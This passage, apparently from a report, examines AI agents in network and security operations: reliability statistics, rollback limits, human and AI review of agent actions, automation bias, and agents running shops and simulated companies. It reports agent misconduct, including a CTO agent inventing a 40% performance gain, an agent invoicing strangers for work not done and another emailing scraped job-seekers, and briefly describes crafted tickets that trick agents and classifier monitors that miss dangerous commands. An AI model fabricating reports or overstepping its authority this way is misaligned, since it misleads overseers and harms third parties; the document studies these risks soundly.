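The lack of outside checking extends well beyond Microsoft. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of cloud computing research, found that every production report it covered on operations agents came from the operator that built the agent, and it found no independent replication. One of those systems, DualLane, still had an agent-caused error rate of 7.1% after more than a year in use.

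### How much evidence a promotion needs

Suppose an agent makes $n$ repairs without a failure, and each repair has the same unknown probability $p$ of failing, independently of the others. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

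*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new operation.

After 300 repairs without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1%. It may be much lower, but 300 repairs are too few to show that. At 1,000 repairs a week, a 1% rate would mean ten failures a week. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

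Under this rule, an organisation needs three weeks without a failure to show that an agent probably fails less than once a week, and three years without one to show that it probably fails less than once a year, however busy the network is. Hardly any company will wait three years, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

The same arithmetic applies to Malik's record of no serious incidents. He doesn't say how many repairs his agents made, but suppose they made 1,000 a day for six months, or about 180,000 in total. The rate of serious incidents would then probably be below one in 60,000, which still allows about six a year at that pace.

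A large cloud company can gather evidence quickly, but it would take longer at CENIC, which has 54 tickets a day. If one kind of fault made up 5% of those tickets, an agent would need almost four months to complete 300 repairs of that kind. Counting repairs of different kinds together would be quicker, but an agent's success with failed links is poor evidence of how well it would handle firewalls.

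An agent can also build a track record at Level 0, where its mistakes do no harm unless a person follows its advice. Malik's system reached 94% accuracy in its recommendations there, and he describes the difficulty of getting approval for the next level as a problem of trust. The hesitation seems reasonable, because at 1,000 repairs a week, a 6% error rate would mean 60 wrong recommendations, and the system would act on them before anyone read them. The accuracy figure also measures only whether the agent chose the repair an engineer would have chosen, and Incident-Arena's agents often failed after making the right changes.

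The more damage a failure would do, the more evidence of reliability an agent needs. A 1% failure rate may be fine for shutting a link that the system can reopen in seconds. But if a failure would destroy a database worth $5 million, a record of 300 actions without a failure is still consistent with a 1% failure rate, and so with an expected loss of up to $50,000 per action. When disasters are rare, a short record reveals little even about the average outcome, which Malik complains that organisations overlook while they fixate on the worst thing an AI system could do.

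### When a clean record misleads

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out that the $3/n$ rule holds only if failures are independent and their probability stays constant. Agents in live networks often violate both conditions.

Rare circumstances may never appear in the record. Suppose a repair is safe unless a backup link is down, which happens once in 1,000 repairs. The probability that 300 repairs never meet this situation is $0.999^{300}$, or about 74%. The rule still gives a correct upper limit for the average repair, but a limit calculated from ordinary days no longer applies when a storm has damaged many backup links.

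A new version of the model or an update to the routers' software can change the probability itself, because the agent may then handle the same alarm differently. An organisation that keeps the agent at Level 3 through such a change is relying on evidence about a system it no longer runs. Returning the agent to Level 1 after every update would be safer, but engineers would then spend much of their time approving routine repairs.

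Attackers look for situations in which an agent will fail. If one wording of a help-desk ticket in 100,000 would trick the agent into opening a firewall, that wording might not appear in ordinary tickets for years, but an attacker who discovers it can send it the same day. Thousands of safe responses to honest tickets are therefore almost no evidence of how the agent would respond to a deliberate attack, and staged attacks provide better evidence.

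Malik's system compares incidents statistically with past ones to try to recognise unfamiliar ones, which it hands to a person. This should catch faults that look strange, but new faults with familiar symptoms are harder to catch, and a competent attacker will try to make an attack look familiar.

### What a rollback can't restore

One of Malik's principles is that every action must be reversible. Stratus, one of the agents in SREGym, uses the same idea. According to *POLAR* (2026), Stratus divides a repair into limited steps, records each action and has a separate agent undo the actions in reverse order if the incident gets worse. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined. Even fewer agents could undo effects outside their own records.

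Some actions can't be undone. If an agent deletes data that nobody has copied, no command can restore it. If it sends a private key to an outsider, the company can replace the key, but the outsider may already have used it to copy files. If it wrongly closes a security alert, no health check would fail and trigger a rollback. An analyst could reopen the alert months later but couldn't recover logs that had expired.

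*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state. A complete record of that state must exist, the agent must have the authority to write it back, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. The paper sorts actions into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act |
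| R1 | Restoring the recorded state | Act, then notify a person |
| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Help from a person, or effort with no clear limit | Ask each time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undoing an agent's edit after another writer had changed a different paragraph in the same file. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's work in all four test files. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit kept the later work, but it had to leave the decision to a person when the agent and the other writer had edited the same line.

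An automatic rollback on a router could easily undo a later security fix. Suppose an agent changes a setting at noon, an engineer blocks an attacker's address at one o'clock, and a failed health check at two restores the configuration from before the agent's change. That would remove the block and let the attacker back in. The system therefore needs to check what else has changed since the agent acted before it rolls anything back.

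The classes are harder to apply than the table suggests. Sufi reviewed 148 ratings of individual tools with help from an AI system, and only 75 matched the pair's draft ratings. Most of the others were higher, meaning harder to undo. The two researchers do not claim that the scheme reduces harm in practice.

They also put any action that affects people's access to a system in R3. Taken literally, this rule would make an agent ask before isolating a laptop, even while an attack was spreading. SENTINEL-RL would let its agent cut off a live session on its own because it counts that as reversible, but requires a person to authorise permanent changes. SENTINEL-RL has the better rule for a fast attack, since waiting could do far more harm than the interruption. But cutting off a session may destroy unsaved work. When Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text, reopening the tabs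 restored some kinds of text but not others.

### A way in when the network is down

A rollback works only if the command can reach the equipment. On 4 October 2021, Facebook disconnected all its data centres and lost the usual means of repairing them. According to Facebook (2021), the cause was a command issued during routine maintenance to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the network linking the data centres. An audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug.

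A second automatic safeguard made the outage worse. Each of Facebook's DNS servers was designed to withdraw its address from the internet if it couldn't reach the data centres, on the assumption that its own connection was faulty. With the backbone down, the servers were still running, but they all withdrew their addresses at once. Other computers could no longer find Facebook, and many of the internal tools engineers would have used to investigate stopped working too.

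Facebook's out-of-band network, a separate route to the equipment for use when the main one fails, was also down, and the company hasn't explained why. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security measures slowed both their entry and their work on the machines. Employees also lost access to email and couldn't enter their offices because their badges had stopped working, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021).

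An AI agent would have had the same problem. An agent that runs on the network it repairs can't send a rollback once it has disconnected itself. If it uses a supplier's model over the internet, it also loses access to the model it needs to decide what to do. A router with a timed commit would restore its old settings automatically, but only if the harmful command was a configuration change that the timer covered.

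People need a backup route into the network that shares as little as possible with the main one: a line from another telecoms company, accounts on each device that work without the central login system, and copies of the configurations stored elsewhere. The agent should have no rights over any of these. Otherwise, a single mistake or instruction planted by an attacker could cut both routes.

Such access also gives an intruder another way in, so an organisation has to guard it closely, which slows the response to a real emergency. Facebook accepted this trade-off, arguing that better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. It credits its regular drills, in which staff take a service or a whole data centre offline, with helping it restart safely when a sudden surge of traffic and electricity use could have caused new failures. But Facebook had never practised losing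 the entire backbone.

### Checks that go out of date

A check that was correct when it was made can be out of date by the time the system acts on it, as happened in Amazon's October 2025 outage. Malik's execution agent locks a router so that other programs cannot change it, but they can still change the routers around it. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) reviews research on runtime assurance, which means checking automated decisions continuously while a system operates.

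One established approach pairs an advanced controller with a simple, well-tested one that takes over when the first approaches unsafe behaviour. This works best when one controller runs one machine. But a mobile network may have separate controllers for energy, capacity and service quality, each operating without information about what the others are about to do.

In an example from Belter and Głąbowski, an energy controller decides on a quiet night to switch off one of a base station's radio channels, and a check confirms that the remaining channels can carry the traffic. Before the channel goes off, a second controller predicts a surge in demand. Both decisions were reasonable, but the check's result no longer holds. Belter and Głąbowski propose storing each action with the assumptions that make it safe and the resources and other controllers it depends on. Just before the action, a separate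 layer of software would test whether those assumptions and dependencies still held. In this case, it might lower the channel's power instead of switching it off.

It is unclear how to get a complete list of the assumptions behind a decision. A language model's account of what its decision depended on is unreliable. The software could draw on the operator's written policies, the state of the network when the agent decided, and the conditions in which similar decisions went well before. Belter and Głąbowski accept that the list may be incomplete. In that case, they would treat a decision as valid only while the observable conditions stay the same, but on a busy network something relevant may change every few seconds.

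Time is another constraint. Some controllers in mobile networks have between 10 milliseconds and one second to complete a whole cycle, so

$$T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{assurance}} + T_{\text{enforcement}} \leq T_{\text{control}}$$

An agent that reasons for minutes can't check decisions as fast as controllers make them, which leaves only simple comparisons. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Checking every pair takes 45 comparisons for 10 controllers and 4,950 for 100. A map of which controllers share resources would reduce this number if someone kept it accurate.

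Once the software finds a conflict, it has to choose which controller should take priority. Belter and Głąbowski propose ranking controllers by how critical their service is, how urgent the action is and the operator's policies. They don't yet have a way to choose between two equally critical controllers, or between aims that can't be compared, such as better radio coverage and cheaper computing. The software also can't simply reverse some actions, such as moving a service to another site, and may need to take a new action to correct them. Belter and Głąbowski haven't yet tested their design in experiments, so it isn't known whether the checks would finish in time on a real network.

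## How well people can supervise fast automated systems

Even with automatic checks, people still have to make some decisions, such as whether to approve an unfamiliar repair or shut down a payment system. Keeping a human in charge is a common answer to worries about AI agents, but how much protection this gives depends on what the organisation asks that person to do, and how often.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

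Suppose an agent at a hospital wants to delete 40 firewall rules that have carried no traffic for three weeks. The pharmacy's ordering system relies on one of those rules when it connects to a supplier once a month. An engineer could supervise the agent in any of four ways.

| Arrangement | What the engineer must know | Time to decide | Errors the engineer can still prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
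| Approval of every action | What each command will do on this network | As long as the work can wait | Any single wrong action |
| Approval of risky actions only | The same, for fewer commands | More for each request | Wrong actions that the filter flags |
| Watching with power to stop | What normal looks like, and how to stop safely | Until the harm is done, perhaps seconds | The rest of a sequence that has visibly gone wrong |
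| Review afterwards | What the agent did and why | Hours or days | Repeats, and lasting harm from reversible actions |

An engineer who approves every deletion has to make 40 decisions, and she can save the pharmacy's rule only if she knows about the monthly order. If she sees only risky actions, a filter has to flag this deletion as riskier than the other 39. Watching the agent work wouldn't help, because every deletion would appear to succeed and the first symptom would come on ordering day. If she reviewed the deletions the next morning, she could compare the deleted rules with a year of traffic and restore the one the pharmacy needs. But a review would come too late if the agent had deleted the pharmacy's database and its backups.

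Approval prompts often leave out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

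Many users move from approving each action to monitoring the system as it works. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary, but he reviews each step when the work affects other teams. This compromise is reasonable for code that he can inspect before it goes live, but a router command usually takes effect at once.

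### How many requests a person can review

Suppose agents on a company's network make 200 approval requests a day, and a careful review takes six minutes. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours, or two and a half eight-hour shifts. Cutting each review to 30 seconds would reduce the total to 100 minutes, which one person could fit around another job. But 30 seconds may only be enough time to read the request, not to check the logs or what else is changing on the network.

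Requests also have to wait their turn. If they arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ an hour, and one reviewer can handle an average of $\mu$ an hour, a standard formula for queues gives the average wait before the reviewer opens a request:

$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu - \lambda)}$$

With an arrival rate $\lambda$ of about 8.3 per hour and a review rate $\mu$ of 10 per hour, the average wait for review is about half an hour. The average criminal intruder in CrowdStrike's data reached a second machine in 29 minutes. A second reviewer on duty around the clock would cut the wait to just over a minute, but the company would pay for six shifts a day to cover two and a half shifts of work.

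Tiredness adds to the problem. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous request up to a capacity $C$ and then becomes less reliable. After $\ell$ requests, the probability of catching a dangerous one is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches only one in five dangerous requests from the 65th request onwards. If the dangerous requests are spread evenly through a day of 200, the reviewer catches about 38% of them. Suppose a filter passes on only 50 requests, which include 90% of the dangerous ones (an invented figure). The reviewer is then fresher and catches about 87% of the dangerous requests it passes on, or 78% of all the dangerous requests.

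Real filters may be much weaker. Turan used a language model to score 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult. The best results came from sending 64–72% of the actions to the simulated reviewer, but 22–56% of the dangerous ones still got through, depending on the reviewer's capacity. When the reviewer received every action, 39–69% of the dangerous ones got through. These results depend on how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire, which Turan did not measure in real people.

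A filter also needs a definition of "risky", and reasonable reviewers may disagree about what counts as risky. When Turan had a language model play reviewers with different attitudes, the pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe.

### How often people stop a bad action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is little evidence of how well they review them, because if 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

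In a more worrying test by Anthropic, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making AI review the default in a product it sells, so an independent test would be valuable. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

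*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements in which 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, while those who reviewed only the ten actions that an AI filter flagged blocked 53.9%. The filter had flagged all seven, so participants in that group had approved every one that went ahead.

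A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly left the decision for later, and they blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. Some of these actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and participants may have welcomed them. Permanently deleting an old work timesheet is more like a mistake an administrator would make, and 12 of the 34 people who reviewed every action approved it. Network engineers would probably recognise more of the dangerous changes on their own systems.

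People with relevant skills also miss errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

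Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. An engineer would face a similar problem with a network change that passes every test but breaks something nobody tested.

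People may examine plans more carefully than single commands. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans. That may be because plans need changing more often, but plans also contain information that a command lacks. At the hospital, a plan that gave "no traffic for three weeks" as the reason for deleting 40 rules would let the engineer see that three weeks was too short. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to approving each action.

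### Automation bias among security analysts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how this can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss problems that the software didn't flag. Some of the older evidence comes from medicine, where a review of studies found that wrong advice from decision-support software led clinicians to make errors.

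*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial at Microsoft in which 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Of the analysts, 56 saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's phishing agent, 52 worked without it, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that an agent was involved.

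The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added false verdicts. Each queue contained one malicious email falsely judged "not malicious". Analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working unaided. When the false verdict was "malicious", the error rates were 54% for analysts who saw it and 48% for those working unaided, a difference that could be due to chance.

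The analysts had some reason to trust the agent. Bono had told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, and their pay depended partly on speed. The verdicts also helped them clear 86% of the harmless emails, compared with 65% for the unaided group.

Bono, who works at Microsoft, concludes that analysts shouldn't spend time on emails the agent labels harmless, because they usually agree with it anyway. Under that arrangement, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the unaided group when the agent made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many under less favourable assumptions. But the trial also supports having analysts recheck a random sample of closed cases without seeing the agent's verdicts, because unaided analysts caught 83% of the emails with false "not malicious" verdicts.

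Even with explanations, people don't reliably supervise automated systems well. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) gave 24 people two kinds of AI explanation for possible security flaws in code. Average accuracy was 46% with one and 53% with the other, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) reported a better result with a tool that points people to the relevant evidence behind an intrusion alert. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5% with one version of the tool but stayed at 65.4% with a version that let users switch between all the evidence and the relevant part. These percentages are consistent with only 13 people judging four alerts each. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before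 they see the AI's advice also helps.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described much of this problem, mainly in industrial plants, with examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators with the rest, which includes taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but automation has removed the routine work through which operators gained and maintained that skill.

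Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the system. Bainbridge described some who came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to build one before taking control. An engineer called at three in the morning, after agents have made sixty changes that week, has no such picture and may have only minutes to decide.

Watching alone doesn't maintain that picture either. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they mean.

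If a computer considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, an agent might restart a program every few hours to clear its memory, and people might not notice the underlying fault until it is so severe that restarting no longer works.

The argument doesn't apply perfectly to networks. Engineers can reread logs after an incident, and many faults give them time to think. Bainbridge also accepts that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. But if agents handled 50 of the 54 tickets that CENIC's engineers opened on an average day, the engineers would have four left, probably difficult ones. Experienced staff might keep up their skills on those, but new staff would have few easy tickets to learn from.

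### What security staff delegate and fear

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations about language models in security operations centres (SOCs) for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The interviewees were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or chief information security officers (CISOs), and three members of red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems to test them. All had used language models.

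The participants mostly had models do text work, such as drafting incident reports and summarising threat news. Engineers also used models to write scripts and detection rules. A majority rejected them for core security decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. But one CISO, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated the triage of logins from places too far apart for the user to have travelled between them in time. One analyst considered automatic containment too risky, while another thought delay was worse, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

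Participants in a study by Thurner and colleagues rated over-reliance as the most serious of the five risks they were asked about, because it could let a real attack through. A few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager described how reviewers might skip one check because the tool has been working well, then another, until the model is making decisions that nobody chose to give it.

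Many participants thought the models lacked context. One manager's model kept flagging nightly backups as data theft because it had no information about the backup schedule. About half blamed such mistakes on their own organisation's failure to supply the right data, often because the data was scattered across products that didn't work well together.

They often lacked the safeguards they recommended, too. Nearly everyone suggested connecting the model to a searchable store of the organisation's own information, but only one reported doing so, and nobody had trained a model further on their own data. They did report having a person check the output, but this kind of check worked poorly in several of the experiments.

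The interviews record opinions, mainly from Western Europeans interested enough in the subject to volunteer. They took place between January 2025 and April 2026, so some complaints about the models may already be out of date. Poorly connected data will probably take longer to fix.

### Who will become a senior analyst

Some participants in Thurner and colleagues' study said that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others thought models were most useful to junior staff. Both could be right, which would complicate training because the staff who benefit most from models couldn't reliably check them. One analyst feared that SOCs would eventually have a generation of staff who couldn't work without the technology.

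*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a cautious way to introduce an AI assistant in a working SOC. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted reports, and analysts made the decisions. The researchers first used it themselves, then offered it to analysts whom managers considered experienced. Those analysts could recognize a bad draft because they had spent years doing the work without help, which their replacements may not have had the chance to do.

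In an invented example, a SOC has ten senior analysts who stay for five years on average, so it needs two new ones a year. Training takes three years and half of the juniors leave before finishing, so the SOC has to hire four juniors a year and keep about nine in post. If agents took over the routine alerts and the SOC kept only three junior posts, it would produce one senior analyst every 18 months, when it needs three. The shortage would be hard to see at first, because the current seniors would still be there. One company could recruit from others, but that would not work if they had all made the same cuts.

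AI could also speed up training. A CISO told Thurner and colleagues that an assistant which writes training material and tests had made onboarding much faster. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, found that about half often turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues, and that senior engineers did so less. The survey measured habits, not skill, so it can't show whether the juniors were learning less. None of these studies followed junior analysts for several years. It is therefore plausible that AI will cause a shortage of senior analysts, but there is little direct evidence so far.

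### Drills, rotation and test cases

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the system by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that is impossible, practise on a simulator. A security operations centre (SOC) could have each analyst spend one day a month investigating alerts without the agent. The investigations would be slower but would also show whether analysts were finding attacks that the agent missed.

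Drills can prepare a team for known emergencies, such as losing a data centre or the AI model itself. A team can't rehearse a fault nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She adds that the most successful automated systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Hollnagel and Dekker warn in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024) that remedies such as training and procedures can make a problem worse.

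An organisation can also insert fake dangerous requests into the approval queue, with a safeguard that prevents them from taking effect. Four a day would give about 80 tests in a working month, enough to measure a 60% catch rate to within about 11 percentage points. If the rate was too low, the organisation could move some decisions elsewhere. The tests might also keep reviewers alert, although Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that this effect could fade quickly.

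Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often just to hold the operator's attention, because the operator will stop trusting it. Fake requests sent to test reviewers could similarly make them distrust the system, or dismiss a real attack as another test. Reviewers should therefore know that the organisation uses such tests, and treat every suspicious request as real until someone confirms otherwise.

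### A second AI as reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands at a steady rate throughout a session, while the human rate fell. But the classifier still let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the model it checks. *Trusting the Tool* reports that AI models auditing code defer to evidence from other software, which resembles automation bias in people.

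Yan separately tested a language model that labelled tools by what they could do, so that a permission rule could allow or block them. When the model labelled each of ten difficult tools ten times, its labels for what a tool does varied for five of them. A rule that should have blocked a whole category would have let through 14% of the tools in it. Sending the model's uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model was often wrong without being uncertain. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

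Adding a person behind the AI reviewer helps only a little. If someone reviewed every command the classifier allowed and caught dangerous ones at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, the share of dangerous commands that got through would fall from about 11% to 9.5%, assuming the person's mistakes were independent of the classifier's. That person would have to read nearly every command. They would probably prevent more harm by reading the agents' plans and any request to do something irreversible, with six minutes for each instead of 30 seconds.

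## Which duties of a CIO, CTO or CISO could pass to software, and what the law requires

At the hospital, somebody decided that an agent could delete firewall rules and that one engineer would be enough to review its requests. Decisions like these belong to the chief information officer (CIO), the chief technology officer (CTO) and the chief information security officer (CISO). No test measures how well an AI agent would do any of these whole jobs, but each job consists of several duties, and some would be much easier to hand over than others.

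### Six duties of IT executives

The second and third columns of the table are judgements based on how agents perform at related work, because nobody seems to have tested most of these duties directly.

| Duty | What an agent can prepare | What it could decide | Who answers for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget and suppliers | Spending forecasts, comparisons of offers, draft contracts | Renewals and small purchases within a limit | The company, because the contract binds it |
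| Architecture | Designs, cost estimates, trial runs | Choices between approved designs that are cheap to reverse | Whoever the company names |
| Accepting risk | Estimates of likelihood and cost | Small exceptions, up to a total limit | The board, by law in many EU sectors |
| Command in a crisis | Timelines, options, draft messages | Fast containment that staff can reverse | A person with authority over the whole organisation |
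| Managing staff | Rotas, job adverts, notes for appraisals | Shift swaps | The employer |
| Answering to the board and regulators | Reports and supporting evidence | Nothing | Directors and named executives |

When a company's cloud contract is about to expire, an AI agent could review past bills, find unused services and ask suppliers for prices. It could also agree to the new contract. Under the E-SIGN Act, a US federal law passed in 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent formed it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it binds.

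The company would then be bound by a bad deal as well as a good one. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong advice about discounted fares. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

Architecture decisions take much longer to prove right or wrong. If a CTO is deciding whether to move the payment system to a cloud provider, an agent could price both options and list the programs that would need rewriting. But the decision commits the company for years, and whether it was right depends on things such as the provider's future price rises. An agent that chose the wrong architecture might get no warning until the mistake was expensive to fix. The law mostly leaves architecture to the company, so it could let an agent make these decisions, but it would have hardly any evidence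 that doing so was wise.

Accepting a risk means choosing to live with a known weakness. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital has a scanner whose maker no longer patches its software, and a new scanner costs $900,000. An agent might estimate a 2% chance each year of a break-in through the old scanner that would cost $5 million, or an average of $100,000 a year. Given those figures, the hospital could reasonably wait a few years to replace it. But the calculation doesn't settle whether patients should bear the risk of cancelled scans, and somebody has to make that choice and defend it.

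A company could still let an agent accept small risks, such as leaving a patch until the weekend. If the agent granted 200 exceptions a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a serious incident, the probability of at least one such incident would be

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

The company therefore needs a limit on the total risk as well as on each exception, and its executives have to set that limit.

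An agent can write the report to the board, but nobody can punish it if the report is wrong, because switching it off is not a punishment. A board can dismiss a CISO, a regulator can fine her and a court can send her to prison.

### Agents in charge of small businesses

The closest experiments to an AI executive have put AI agents in charge of shops and start-ups. Since April 2026, an agent called Luna has run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. According to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026), Luna chose the products, set the prices and hired the staff, and after five months the bank balance was $61,186.

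The shop took in about $20,000 over that period, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for the model, according to the German trade report *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes the shop as "down $62,000", but that figure may be the remaining balance rather than the loss. At the rate the balance has fallen, the money would last about eight more months.

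Luna's record as a manager matters more here than its sales. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and posted an employee's salary in a public channel. According to etailment, Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the employees watched for problems themselves.

In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but hadn't applied it. It made the recommendation only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its policies and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

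Reports disagree about what happened before that. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* describes repeated warnings and extra training, whereas Entrepreneur reports that Luna responded to lateness only with reassurances. The shop's employees legally work for Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, so Luna could not employ or dismiss anyone by itself.

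Andon Labs organises its shops and cafés under a lead agent that acts as chief executive, while other agents handle purchasing, customers and deliveries (Fortune, 2026). An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), suggests that such a hierarchy may add little. One agent ran vending machines in Anthropic's offices, and another supervised it as chief executive. The supervisor reduced discounts by about 80%, but it also tripled refunds and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

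Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee told them about the law. The business did start to make money, but Anthropic credits the AI chief executive less than better tools and a rule that the shopkeeping agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

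Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, describes an experiment in which the journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company with agents in most of the senior posts, including CTO. The CTO agent once reported that mobile performance had risen by 40%, although no development work had been done. Ratliff estimates that the agents made up 10% of what they told him, and these inventions then stayed in their memory as facts. A board that relied on such a CTO would have to check the agent's reports against the systems themselves.

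Shorter trials went worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. One had invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and another had emailed about 780 job seekers whose addresses it had collected from a web forum. Three days is very little time to start a business, so the misconduct is more informative than the lack of revenue, although the instruction set no limits.

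### Simulated companies

Simulations can run for longer and compare more models. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), 16 models each had three attempts at running a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. They set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers. They had to infer customer satisfaction from sales, cancellations and complaints.

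| Model | Final cash, best attempt | Attempts ending in bankruptcy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | $15.8 million | not reported |

The other 12 models all finished with less than $100,000 or went bankrupt every time. The fixed rules had an advantage because the researchers searched for the settings that worked best in this simulation. A real company can't replay its own history to find the best prices.

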